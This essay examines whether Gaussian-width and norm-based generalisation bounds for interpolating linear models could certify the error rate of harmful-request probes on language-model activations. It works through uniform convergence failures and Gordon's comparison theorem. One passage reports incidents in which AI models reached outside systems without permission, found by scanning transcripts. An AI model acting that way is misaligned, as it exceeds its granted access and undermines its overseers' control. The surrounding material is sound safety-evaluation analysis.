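# Can Gaussian-width norm bounds certify the held-out behaviour of models that fit safety data exactly?

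## The claim to be certified and the models concerned

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the error a trained model can make on examples outside its training data. Textbooks long warned that a model which reproduces its training data perfectly, mistakes included, would predict badly. Large neural networks did reproduce their training data perfectly and predicted well all the same, so statisticians looked for an explanation in the simplest setting with that behaviour: linear regression with more coefficients than data points. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro conjectured in 2020 that the length of the coefficient vector controls the error there. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved this for inputs with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Roughly, the expected squared error on a new example is at most

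‖w‖² · Tr Σ / n,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the coefficient vector, Tr Σ the mean squared length of an input and n the number of training examples. The general theorem measures a whole set of candidate models by its Gaussian width, which is the expected largest inner product between a member of the set and a random Gaussian vector. For the set of all vectors up to a given length, it reduces to this formula.

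Koehler and colleagues wanted to use their inequality to explain a statistical puzzle, but a safety engineer might want to use it to support a claim such as "this detector of harmful requests errs on at most 2% of the requests it has not seen". A certificate here is an upper limit on a failure rate, at a stated confidence, that someone can compute from observations under stated assumptions.

### Loss on the training prompts and loss on the next one

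The running example is a probe, a linear classifier applied to a language model's internal activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, represents each piece of text at each layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 prompts, labels each one +1 (harmful) or −1 (harmless), records one activation vector per prompt, and fits 4,096 weights so that the weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. Real probes are similar. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained detectors of harmful requests on four models with activation vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, using only 450 labelled prompts.

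Write x for an activation vector, y for its label and w for the weights. The training loss is the average squared error on the n prompts the engineer has:

L̂(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)².

The population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same squared error on a fresh prompt from the same source. The safety claim concerns L, which nobody observes, although anyone with the data can compute L̂.

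Theorems that connect the two assume that the training prompts and the fresh one are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from one source and no prompt depends on another. Safety data rarely meet this assumption. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Its writers produced 25 prompts of each type and wrote the unsafe ones as counterparts to the safe ones, so the prompts are not independent. For example, a question about killing a Python process is matched with one about killing a person. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes 55 probes, one per category of harm, each built from ten harmful and ten ordinary prompts with activations taken at every token. This gives each probe many more than twenty vectors, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent either.

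If annotators mislabel 5% of prompts at random, the best possible predictor outputs 0.9 for a truly harmful prompt and −0.9 for a harmless one, and its expected squared error is still 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This error is the noise level σ², the part of the label's variance that no predictor can explain from the input. In the linear model of Koehler and colleagues, the population loss is σ² plus a term that grows as w moves away from the best weights w*. A probe that matches all 1,000 labels exactly, including the wrong ones, is called an interpolator. It has L̂ = 0 and L of at least 0.19, so any useful bound for it has to account for a gap at least as large as the noise.

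### Why the probe can fit any labels

The probe is overparameterised: it has d = 4,096 weights and n = 1,000 examples. Suppose the 1,000 activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Take one of them, xᵢ, and remove from it everything that the other 999 can reproduce. Something is left over, and after rescaling it gives a vector uᵢ whose inner product is 1 with xᵢ and 0 with every other training vector. Now set

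w = y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ + … + yₙuₙ.

On prompt j every term vanishes except the j-th, so the output is exactly yⱼ. The argument doesn't depend on the labels, so it holds for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of assigning them, including random ones. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) contains a lemma of this kind for data with some flipped labels. The lemma uses the fact that n random directions in a space of at least n dimensions are linearly independent with probability one.

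For example, two prompts might be represented in three dimensions by x₁ = (1, 0, 1) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1). If their labels are +1 and −1, the shortest weight vector w that fits them exactly is (1, −1, 0), which has length 1.41. If both labels are +1, the shortest is (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which has length 0.82. The inputs are similar, so telling them apart takes a longer w than treating them alike. Training loss is zero in both cases but the length of w differs, which is a first hint of why a bound might use length.

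Tsatsos subtracts the average training vector from every input. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so they are no longer linearly independent, but the probe's constant offset restores the missing degree of freedom and an exact fit is still possible. An exact fit is impossible if two prompts have identical activations and opposite labels.

Many weight vectors also fit the training data exactly. In the running example, 3,096 directions are perpendicular to every training vector, and adding any multiple of one to w changes the outputs on new prompts but not on the training data. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of these solutions. Koehler and colleagues give it in closed form as ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y, where the rows of X are the activation vectors and Y lists the labels. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers that get every training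 point right, under two idealised models of the data. With few examples per dimension, the classifiers that gradient descent finds predict better than the vast majority of the others, so we can infer very little about a model's behaviour on new prompts from zero training error alone.

### Where safety models fit exactly, and where they stop short

Real activations are often linearly separable. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six human-written datasets layer by layer with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two classes. It reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer, including 26 of 28 layers for HateXplain, a collection of hate speech. But the probes that Gao and colleagues recommend reached only 74% to 79% held-out accuracy on HateXplain at the best layer, depending on the language model.

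A probe can get every label right and still have nonzero loss. Most probes minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)) for a score s, which is positive at every finite score. When a boundary separates the classes, scaling up its weights always lowers this loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Gao and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is a penalty on the squared length of w, which gives a finite solution and keeps the training loss above zero. They also found that, on HateXplain, tuning the penalty's strength on validation data beat a preset strength by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points at the best layer.

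Other published probes also stop short of fitting their training data exactly. Tsatsos used the default penalty of a standard software library. So did Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, for linear probes trained on as few as one to ten positive examples alongside 1,750 ordinary emails (for spam) or 340 honest answers (for dishonesty). Their attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had no penalty, but training ended once progress stalled. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes training a small neural network on 4,096-dimensional Llama activations for a set number of passes through the data. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), part of a production defence against jailbreaks, can join the activations of several layers into one longer vector, which adds parameters. However,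 their training objective averages scores over a sliding window of tokens and gives extra weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so it is quite different from squared error on independent examples.

Models other than probes are less likely to fit their data exactly. Refusal fine-tuning trains the language model itself to decline harmful requests, normally with a per-token loss that, like the logistic loss, never reaches zero at finite weights. Reward models learn to score answers from human comparisons, and if two annotators rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, no model can match both.

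In most cases, then, an engineer who wanted a safety model that interpolates exactly would have to build it on purpose. This is easy in the running example. The engineer drops the penalty, replaces the logistic loss with squared error and applies the closed formula for ŵ, which takes a computer about a second. The hate-speech figures give some reason to doubt that the result is a better detector than the penalised probe.

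### Two meanings of "held-out"

A held-out test measures a model on examples that played no part in its training. These examples may come from the same source as the training data, as when someone shuffles 1,200 prompts, trains on 1,000 and tests on the rest. They may also be a new kind of input. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from the original one. Both test sets were held out, but only the one from the original hospital met the assumption that training and test data share a source.

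A change in training can help in one sense and hurt in the other. Tyagi and Heimersheim added many ordinary emails to a handful of spam examples in the training data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of spam their best probes detected rose by 9 percentage points on average for unseen emails from the same collection, but fell by 3 points for text messages.

Tsatsos's main test falls between testing on the same source and testing on a new one. Each probe scored a type of XSTest prompt absent from its training data, though the same people had written those prompts to the same plan. The chance that a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one was 0.88 to 0.93 across the four models. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, it was 0.67 to 0.84. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, also lists robustness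 to such shifts as an unsolved problem. Koehler and colleagues' theorem covers only fresh examples from the same source.

### Present evidence, and four tests for a bound

Developers currently support their safety claims with other kinds of evidence. In the misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expresses its confidence in words, calling severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely". It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, details of how it trained the current models and an assessment of their behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the chapter for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities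 were limited, but they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Developers also search large sets of records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes scanning about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached outside systems without permission. An earlier search of 141,000 had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident; the wider search found nothing further of similar severity. These methods produce judgements and counts, but no limit on a failure rate at a stated confidence. They also concern whole AI systems, whereas a norm bound for a probe could at most certify one component, such as a classifier that blocks requests.

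Even in that smaller role, the bound must meet four requirements. The first is that it holds under assumptions someone can check. Koehler and colleagues assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that each label equals a linear score plus noise independent of the input. Labels that are always +1 or −1 do not have that form, and the engineer has 1,000 activation vectors for judging whether the inputs are close to Gaussian.

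The certificate must be computable from what the engineer observes. The engineer knows the length of ŵ and the number of prompts, but does not directly observe the covariance Σ, which describes the source of the prompts rather than the sample. Nobody knows the noise level or the ideal weights w*.

With labels of ±1, a probe that outputs zero for every prompt has a squared loss of exactly 1, so a bound above 1 on held-out loss does not show that the trained probe does any better. A useful bound has to be far lower, because a detector that misses 1% of a million harmful requests lets 10,000 through.

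The certified claim must also address the failure that matters, which is passing harmful requests as safe. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a probe that classifies every request as safe has an overall error rate of only 1%. Labels can hide failures too. Tsatsos points out that the OR-Bench labels are the verdicts of a moderation procedure, not an independent record of harm. If such a procedure consistently labels some kind of dangerous request as safe, and a probe learns to do the same, the error that the theorem bounds does not include those mistakes.

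## Why the bound covers only models with zero training error

The formula ‖w‖² · Tr Σ / n applies only to weight vectors whose training loss is exactly zero, so it does not cover the usual penalised probe. The restriction arose from a dispute, mostly between 2018 and 2020, over whether the standard method of proving generalisation bounds works at all for a model that has fitted noise.

### The classical argument

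The training loss is a biased estimate of the population loss, because the engineer chose the weights to make it small. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds at once for every predictor in a set fixed before anyone sees the data. If the set contains the trained model, the guarantee covers it, however training arrived at it. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, gives the typical form. With high probability, every predictor f in the set satisfies

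L(f) − L̂(f) < C · √(capacity / n),

where the capacity measures how rich the set is and C stands for constants and logarithms. Once the capacity is comparable to n, the right-hand side is too large to exclude anything.

For linear predictors, the natural set is a norm ball, meaning all weight vectors w of length at most B. Rademacher complexity measures the ball's capacity by how well its members can match random signs. Each training input xᵢ gets a random sign sᵢ, and the complexity is the expected value of the largest average of sᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ over all w in the ball. It is at most √(B² · E‖x‖² / n), where E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of an input and n is the number of training examples. If B and E‖x‖² stay fixed, this bound shrinks as n grows.

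### Fitting noise makes the weights longer

When the labels contain noise, B does not stay fixed. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) studies kernel machines, which are linear predictors on a very large set of features computed from the input. It proves that, with the widely used Gaussian kernel, fitting noisy labels by a fixed margin requires a norm that grows nearly exponentially with the number of examples. In one experiment with two well-separated classes, 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%, the lowest achievable with that noise.

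In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) built a linear model in which we can calculate this growth exactly. Each input has a few signal coordinates with variance 1, which determine the label up to noise of variance σ². It also has D "junk" coordinates, each with variance λ/D and unrelated to the label. For every n, they let D grow without limit. The junk parts of any two inputs then become perpendicular, and each has squared length λ.

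The junk therefore gives every training example a private direction. To correct an error r on one example, add r/λ times its junk part to the weights. This changes the output on that example by r, leaves the other examples alone and adds r²/λ to the squared length. Absorbing n noise values with mean square σ² in this way gives

‖ŵ‖² ≈ σ²n / λ.

The junk part of a new input is perpendicular to the junk parts of the training inputs, so the memorised noise doesn't affect new predictions. On the signal coordinates, the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ behaves like least squares with a penalty of λ on the squared weights. If λ grows more slowly than n, the penalty matters less as n increases, and the population loss approaches σ², the best possible value. The squared length of ŵ keeps growing, however. With σ² = 0.19 and λ = √n, it is about 19 for 10,000 examples and 190 for a million.

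In this model the classical argument gives no useful bound. If λ also grows with n, the mean squared length of an input is roughly λ, so the Rademacher complexity bound is about √(σ²n/λ · λ/n) = σ, however many examples there are. Converting this to a bound on squared loss requires multiplying by a factor that depends on the largest label and the largest prediction. Both increase with n, because more Gaussian draws produce more extreme values, so the bound on squared loss goes to infinity.

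The expected largest difference between L and L̂, over all weight vectors no longer than ŵ, tends to infinity (Zhou and colleagues, Theorem 3.2), so a more careful proof would not help. For a long w, this difference is roughly ‖w‖² times the sample's error in estimating the variance along w. The worst such error shrinks like √(λ/n), but ‖ŵ‖² grows like n/λ, so the product grows like √(n/λ).

The ball contains predictors whose population loss exceeds their training loss. Some junk direction will correlate with a signal coordinate by chance. With 10,000 examples, λ = 100, σ² = 0.19 and, for simplicity, w* = 0, a predictor can split a squared length of 19 equally between the signal coordinate and that junk direction, with the sign that makes the two partly cancel on the training data. Its training loss is then about 7.9 and its population loss about 9.7. With a million examples and λ = 1,000,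 the same construction gives a training loss of about 89 and a population loss of about 95. The guarantee has to cover such a predictor because it lies in the ball, even though nobody would deploy it, since outputting zero every time would have a loss of only 0.19.

### The smallest possible set fails too

A norm ball contains many predictors that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, asked what happens if we throw all of those out. Their interest came from experiments with five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the number of examples n increased, the test error fell roughly like n^−0.43, while two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. More data made the guarantees worse, although Nagarajan and Kolter had added no label noise. (The bounds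 behaved better when training used larger batches.)

The tightest bound that uniform convergence can give for a particular algorithm is defined by first excluding some unusual datasets with total probability δ, then keeping only the models that the algorithm outputs on the remaining datasets. The bound is the largest absolute difference between population loss and training loss across all pairings of these models and datasets. If even this bound is large, no other choice of set can make a uniform convergence bound small.

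Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a very simple classifier can give the correct label a much higher score on training examples than on fresh inputs. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where y is the label (±1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part made of D Gaussian coordinates with total variance 32. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the signal weights to 2nu and the noise weights to the sum of each training example's noise part multiplied by its label. On a fresh input, the signal adds 4 to the correct label's score, and the noise adds almost nothing if D is much larger than n. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more because the noise weights include that example's own noise.

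If we reverse the noise part of every training example and keep the labels, the score in favour of the correct label becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, and setting aside rare datasets can't remove all such pairs. The classifier's error rate is close to 0 on fresh inputs but 100% on the reversed data, and this gap makes the tightest bound nearly vacuous.

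Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified every point in the new dataset, even though its test error had kept falling as they added training data.

Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to interpolators in the junk-features model. Their Theorem 3.3 applies to any interpolating algorithm whose population loss approaches σ² and whose signal weights stay the same when all the junk features change sign. The minimum-norm interpolator and several others meet these conditions. For any set of typical datasets with probability above one half, the largest two-sided gap is at least 3σ² in the limit. This is too large to explain the algorithm's success, which would require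 a bound that approaches σ².

The proof is short when the labels are pure noise and there are no signal coordinates. Let X hold the inputs and Y the labels. Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero and the labels don't depend on them, so the dataset (−X, Y) is as probable as (X, Y). Since the typical datasets have more than half of the probability, they include both members of some such pair. Train on (−X, Y). The resulting weights w̃ satisfy −Xw̃ = Y, which means that Xw̃ = −Y. On the original dataset, w̃ therefore outputs −yᵢ wherever the label is yᵢ. Each error is 2yᵢ, and the average squared error is

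L̂(w̃) = (4/n) Σᵢ yᵢ² → 4σ².

The population loss of w̃ approaches σ², as it does for every typical output of the algorithm, and the difference is 3σ². For the minimum-norm interpolator, w̃ is −ŵ.

### Which error a certificate has to exclude

In these last two proofs, the counterexample is a good model that looks bad on a particular sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that a guarantee of good performance doesn't need to rule this out. It only needs to show that bad models are unlikely to look good on the training data. The same is true for a safety engineer, since a detector that does better on new requests than on the training prompts harms nobody. Zhou and colleagues concede the same point about their own Theorem 3.3.

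Two-sided convergence limits |L − L̂|, whereas one-sided convergence limits only L − L̂. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result holds only for two-sided bounds, but they argue that all existing techniques in effect control the two-sided gap. They include PAC-Bayes bounds in this claim, although these usually appear in one-sided form and concern the average loss of a model drawn at random from a distribution.

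No similar theorem can rule out one-sided convergence for every set. If an algorithm's loss approaches σ², one can define the typical datasets as those on which it did well, which makes the one-sided gap small by construction. This can't support a certificate, because it assumes what the engineer wants to establish. The divergence over norm balls is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues proved it for the two-sided gap and expect the one-sided gap to diverge as well. The predictor constructed above errs in the harmful direction, since its loss is 7.9 in training but 9.7 on fresh inputs.

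Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, took a different way out. They also showed that two-sided convergence fails for minimum-norm interpolation, but they applied it to a surrogate, ŵ₀, which is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Since L̂(ŵ) = 0, one can write

L(ŵ) = [L(ŵ) − L(ŵ₀)] + [L(ŵ₀) − L̂(ŵ₀)] + L̂(ŵ₀).

The last term is the average squared noise, which approaches σ². Uniform convergence over the possible surrogates makes the middle term vanish. The first term is the extra loss from fitting the noise, and an earlier analysis by Bartlett and others showed that it also vanishes if the covariance has the right shape. Negrea and colleagues first claimed their result under slightly weaker conditions, but after Alexander Tsigler found an error, they adopted the conditions of the earlier analysis.

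The surrogate argument soundly explains why interpolation can work, but an engineer can't compute ŵ₀ because nobody has the noise-free labels. Koehler and colleagues add that the argument does not identify low norm as the reason for good predictions, and does not give a worst-case loss for other low-norm interpolators.

### Keeping only the predictors that fit

Belkin doubted that any bound of the classical type could succeed. Suppose someone replaces a fraction q of the labels in a two-class problem with coin flips. The best possible error rate is then at least q/2, and random guessing achieves 1/2. A useful bound for a classifier with no training errors must lie between the two. At q = 0.8 that range is 40% to 50%, so the bound can exceed the true error rate by a factor of at most 1.25. In experiments, interpolating kernel machines came close to the best possible error rate even at this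 noise level. Belkin knew of no general bounds that tight, and argued that the capacity term would have to "magically" reflect the noise level.

Zhou and colleagues answered by changing the set. Instead of all predictors in the norm ball, they considered only those that also fit the training data exactly, and asked for the largest value of

L(w) over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B and L̂(w) = 0.

The set of predictors now depends on the sample, which makes this a weaker notion of uniform convergence, but Vapnik in 1982 and Valiant in 1984 already used it for problems without noise. Requiring zero training error excludes the predictors behind both failure results, since the sign-flipped model has a training loss of 4σ² on the original data and the long vector from the norm ball has one of 7.9. With zero training error, the gap is just L(w), so one-sided and two-sided convergence are the same.

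We can work out the worst case in the junk-features model. Every interpolator is ŵ plus some vector v that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. If its length is at most B, then ‖v‖² is at most B² − ‖ŵ‖². In a set of lecture slides, UBC's *Does any of this stuff even work?* (2022), this appears as a smaller ball centred on ŵ. How much harm v can do depends on κ, the largest population variance along any unit direction perpendicular to the training inputs. Zhou and colleagues proved that the worst loss is

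L(ŵ) + κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²),

plus a remainder that vanishes in this model.

To estimate κ, suppose v puts weight s on a signal coordinate. On each training example, the junk must cancel the resulting output, which costs about s²/λ in squared length per example and s²n/λ in total. A unit vector can therefore afford only s² ≈ λ/n, and this is κ. Now let B be α times the minimum norm. Since ‖ŵ‖² ≈ σ²n/λ, the worst loss is

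σ² + (λ/n)(α² − 1)(σ²n/λ) = α²σ².

This is Theorem 4.1 of Zhou and colleagues. It holds with equality in the limit, so some interpolator with that norm does have a loss this high, and no argument that uses only the norm and the exact fit can give a smaller bound in this model. An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum has a loss of at most 1.21σ². With σ² = 0.19, the bound reaches 1 at about 2.3 times the minimum norm, which makes it useless for labels of ±1. The norm must therefore be close to the minimum, and an engineer who uses an iterative optimiser instead of the closed formula has to check that it is.

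### Why the constant has to be one

Zhou and colleagues had first predicted the α² law from their broader conjecture, which Koehler and colleagues later proved for Gaussian inputs. Under this conjecture, for a much wider range of data, every interpolator of length at most B has a population loss of at most

B² · E‖x‖² / n,

plus a term that vanishes as n grows. In the junk-features model with growing λ, substituting B² = σ²n/λ and E‖x‖² ≈ λ gives σ², exactly the right answer. This also deals with Belkin's objection in that setting, since the norm carries the information about the noise: noisier labels require longer weights.

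A bound of almost this form had existed since 2010. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari had shown, for general distributions, that L(w) − L̂(w) is at most a constant times

B²ξ/n + √(L̂(w) · B²ξ/n),

where ξ is a high-probability limit on the squared length of the inputs. They called such bounds optimistic rates, because the second term disappears when the training loss is zero. But Zhou and colleagues report that the proof gives a factor as large as 200,000 log³ n. For 1,000 examples that is about 66 million, and with B²ξ/n = 0.19 the bound on the loss would be roughly 12.5 million.

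Learning theorists often tolerate large constants because, when B is fixed, B²ξ/n times any constant goes to zero as n grows. When a model fits noise, B² grows with n, so B²ξ/n converges to σ² and more data can't reduce it further. The logarithm makes the old bound worse. Even a constant of 2 would leave the bound at 2σ², twice the true loss.

Optimistic rates apply to predictors with nonzero training loss, which the conjecture leaves out. Zhou and colleagues named optimistic rates with tight constants as a natural next step, and in 2021 Koehler and colleagues still listed near-interpolators as an open problem. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to a probe whose penalty keeps the training loss at 0.01, even if its weights have a smaller norm than those of every interpolator.

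## The Gaussian-width theorem and how it is proved

Koehler and colleagues proved the conjecture with a theorem that covers any compact (closed and bounded) set of candidate models, including norm balls as a special case. The hardest part of the proof is a comparison theorem for random matrices that Yehoram Gordon published in 1985. The other steps are short, and each assumption about the data is used in a specific one of them, so we can see what a real probe would have to satisfy.

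### The data model

The n inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and there are at least as many weights as examples. Each label is

yᵢ = ⟨w*, xᵢ⟩ + ξᵢ,

where w* is a fixed, unknown weight vector and the noise ξᵢ has variance σ² and is independent of the inputs. The proof takes the noise to be Gaussian for simplicity, but sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are about as rare, would also do. There is no restriction on w* or Σ. The population loss is then

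L(w) = σ² + (w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*).

The second term is the mean squared difference between the scores that w and w* give to a fresh input.

A Gaussian input x has the same distribution as Σ^½H, where H is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and Σ^½ is the matrix square root of Σ. The score ⟨w, x⟩ therefore has the same distribution as ⟨Σ^½w, H⟩, so we can move the covariance Σ from the inputs into the weights and work with H.

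### Width and radius

For a set S of vectors, the Gaussian width and the radius are

W(S) = E sup |⟨s, H⟩| and rad(S) = sup ‖s‖,

with both suprema over all s in S. A single vector of length 1 has a width of about 0.8. The ball of all vectors up to length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has the same radius but a width of about 64, because it contains a vector pointing along H whatever H turns out to be, and H has a length of about √4096.

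The theorem applies these measures to Σ^½K, where K is the set of candidate weight vectors. The width of Σ^½K is the expected size of the largest score that any candidate gives to a random input. If K is the ball of weight vectors up to length B, the highest-scoring candidate points along x and scores B‖x‖, so

W(Σ^½K) = B · E‖x‖ ≤ B · √(E‖x‖²) = B√(Tr Σ).

The radius of Σ^½K, written rad, is B√‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance along any direction. This radius limits how much the largest score varies between draws of H. The probability that the largest score differs from its mean by more than t is at most 2·exp(−t²/(2·rad²)). For the unit ball in 4,096 dimensions, the largest score averages 64 and stays within 3 of that at least 97% of the time.

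*Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for Gaussian inputs, the Rademacher complexity used in the classical argument equals W(Σ^½K)/√n exactly for a set K of linear predictors. This is because multiplying each input by a random sign and averaging the results gives a Gaussian vector with covariance Σ/n, which has the same distribution as x/√n. The new theorem therefore uses the same measure of capacity as the classical argument, but applies only to interpolators.

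### The statement

Split the covariance as Σ = Σ₁ + Σ₂ by assigning each of its principal directions to one part or the other. Write W₂ and R₂ for the width and radius of Σ₂^½K, and s* for √(w*ᵀΣ₂w*), the standard deviation of the true score that comes from the directions in Σ₂. Fix a set K and a failure probability δ of at most 1/4. Theorem 1 of Koehler and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in K with zero training loss satisfies

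L(w) ≤ (1 + β)/n · [W₂ + (R₂ + s*) · √(2 log(32/δ))]²,

where β = C₁ · (√(log(1/δ)/n) + √(rank Σ₁/n)) for some constant C₁ ≤ 66, and n is large enough that β ≤ 1.

The main term is W₂²/n. The terms with R₂ and s* allow for an unlucky draw of the data. s* is unknown, but in this model the mean squared label is at least s*² + σ², so s* is at most 1 if the labels are ±1. The factor 1 + β covers other fluctuations and the amount the split adds to the bound. With the constant C₁ = 66, the condition β ≤ 1 requires about 13,000 examples at 95% confidence, even if Σ₁ is zero. Slides by Koehler and colleagues give the limiting form, in which the worst loss is at most (1 + o(1)) · W₂²/n as long as the rank of Σ₁ is small compared with n.

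K has to contain the trained model, but it doesn't have to contain w*.

### Why the large-variance directions are split off

Suppose one direction of activation space has variance 4,095 and the other 4,095 directions have variance 1 each. The trace of Σ is 8,190, and half of it comes from a single direction. The effective rank r(Σ) = Tr Σ / ‖Σ‖ is only 2. The length of an input then depends heavily on one random number, so the largest score fluctuates a lot and the radius term is large. For a ball with B ≥ ‖w*‖, the terms with R₂ and s* can multiply the main term by as much as

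(1 + 2√(2 log(32/δ) / r(Σ₂)))².

Without a split, this factor is about 37 at δ = 0.05. Moving the one large direction into Σ₁ raises the effective rank of the rest to 4,095 and lowers the factor to 1.24. It also halves the trace in the main term, but adds a term proportional to √(1/n) to β.

We can leave a few high-variance directions out of the width because the training data determine their weights accurately. With a thousand examples, a wrong weight on one such direction causes large training errors. An interpolator has no training error, so it would have to cancel these errors using the other 4,095 directions, and W₂ already limits how much they can cancel.

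### Rewriting the worst case

For the main argument, we leave the split aside and take Σ₂ = Σ. Let the rows of X be the inputs and the entries of Y the labels. Since the inputs are Gaussian, we can write X = ZΣ^½, where Z is an n × d matrix with independent standard normal entries. This is the first step that uses the Gaussian assumption. We can rescale non-Gaussian inputs to have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, but in general those coordinates are neither normal nor independent.

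Now describe each candidate by v = Σ^½(w − w*) instead of w. Its loss is σ² + ‖v‖². Zero training loss means that Xw = Y, and subtracting Xw* from both sides turns this into Zv = ξ, where ξ lists the n noise values. The worst loss of any interpolator in K is therefore

σ² + max ‖v‖² over all allowed v with Zv = ξ.

To remove the n equations, introduce a vector λ with n entries and consider

max over v, min over λ of ‖v‖² + ⟨λ, Zv − ξ⟩.

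If v satisfies all the equations, the second term is zero for every λ. If v violates any of them, λ can be chosen to make the expression as negative as we like, so that v cannot attain the maximum. The value is therefore unchanged, but Z now appears only in the product ⟨λ, Zv⟩, which is the form that Gordon's theorem requires.

### Gordon's comparison theorem

Gordon's theorem lets us replace the random matrix by two random vectors. Let G have n and H have d independent standard normal entries, and replace

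⟨λ, Zv⟩ by ‖v‖⟨G, λ⟩ + ‖λ‖⟨H, v⟩.

With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 activations, this reduces about 4.1 million random numbers to 5,096. If Φ is the max-min value of the original problem and φ that of the replacement, then for every t

P(Φ > t) ≤ 2 · P(φ ≥ t).

Any upper limit that holds with high probability for the simple problem therefore also holds for the hard problem, with at most twice the failure probability.

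Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, illustrate this with the smallest singular value of a random matrix Z, which is the minimum length of Za over unit vectors a. The length of Za is the maximum of ⟨b, Za⟩ over unit vectors b, so finding the smallest singular value is a min-max problem, and Gordon's theorem gives a lower limit. After the replacement, the maximum over b is ‖G‖ + ⟨H, a⟩, and minimising over a leaves ‖G‖ − ‖H‖. If Z has 4,096 rows and 1,000 columns, ‖G‖ is close to √4096 = 64 and ‖H‖ is close to √1000 ≈ 31.6, so the smallest singular value is unlikely to be much below 32.4. By the explicit inequality, it is above 27 with 99% probability.

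The theorem works because the two random expressions have nearly matching covariances. First add a term g‖λ‖‖v‖ to the original, where g is one more standard normal number. Both expressions then have variance 2‖λ‖²‖v‖². Now compare their values at two points, (v, λ) and (v′, λ′). The covariance in the replacement minus the covariance in the original is

(‖v‖‖v′‖ − ⟨v, v′⟩) · (⟨λ, λ′⟩ − ‖λ‖‖λ′‖).

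An inner product is never larger than the product of the lengths, so the left factor is at least zero and the right factor is at most zero. The replacement's values at different v are therefore no more correlated than the original's. Less correlated random values tend to have a larger maximum because there are more independent chances of a high value. If v = v′, the difference is zero, so the inner minimisation over λ behaves the same way in both problems. Under these conditions, Gordon's general result gives the inequality between probabilities.

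The factor of 2 comes from the extra number g. Half the time g is positive, and the added term can then only raise the max-min value. Removing that term therefore at most doubles the probability that the value exceeds t.

This step depends most on Gaussian inputs, because covariances fully determine a Gaussian process but only partly determine other processes. Koehler and colleagues write that their techniques depend crucially on Gaussian inputs, although they expect a similar bound to hold more widely. *Optimistic Rates* uses the same comparison and assumption. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) also assumes Gaussian inputs, with equal variance in every direction. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) allows other inputs if they meet a uniform concentration condition, but its result concerns minimum-norm interpolators rather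 than every interpolator in a set.

The comparison also holds the noise ξ fixed while Z varies, which is valid only if the noise is independent of the inputs. With labels of ±1, the noise is the difference between the label and the best linear score. That difference depends on the input, so this step already fails for the probe.

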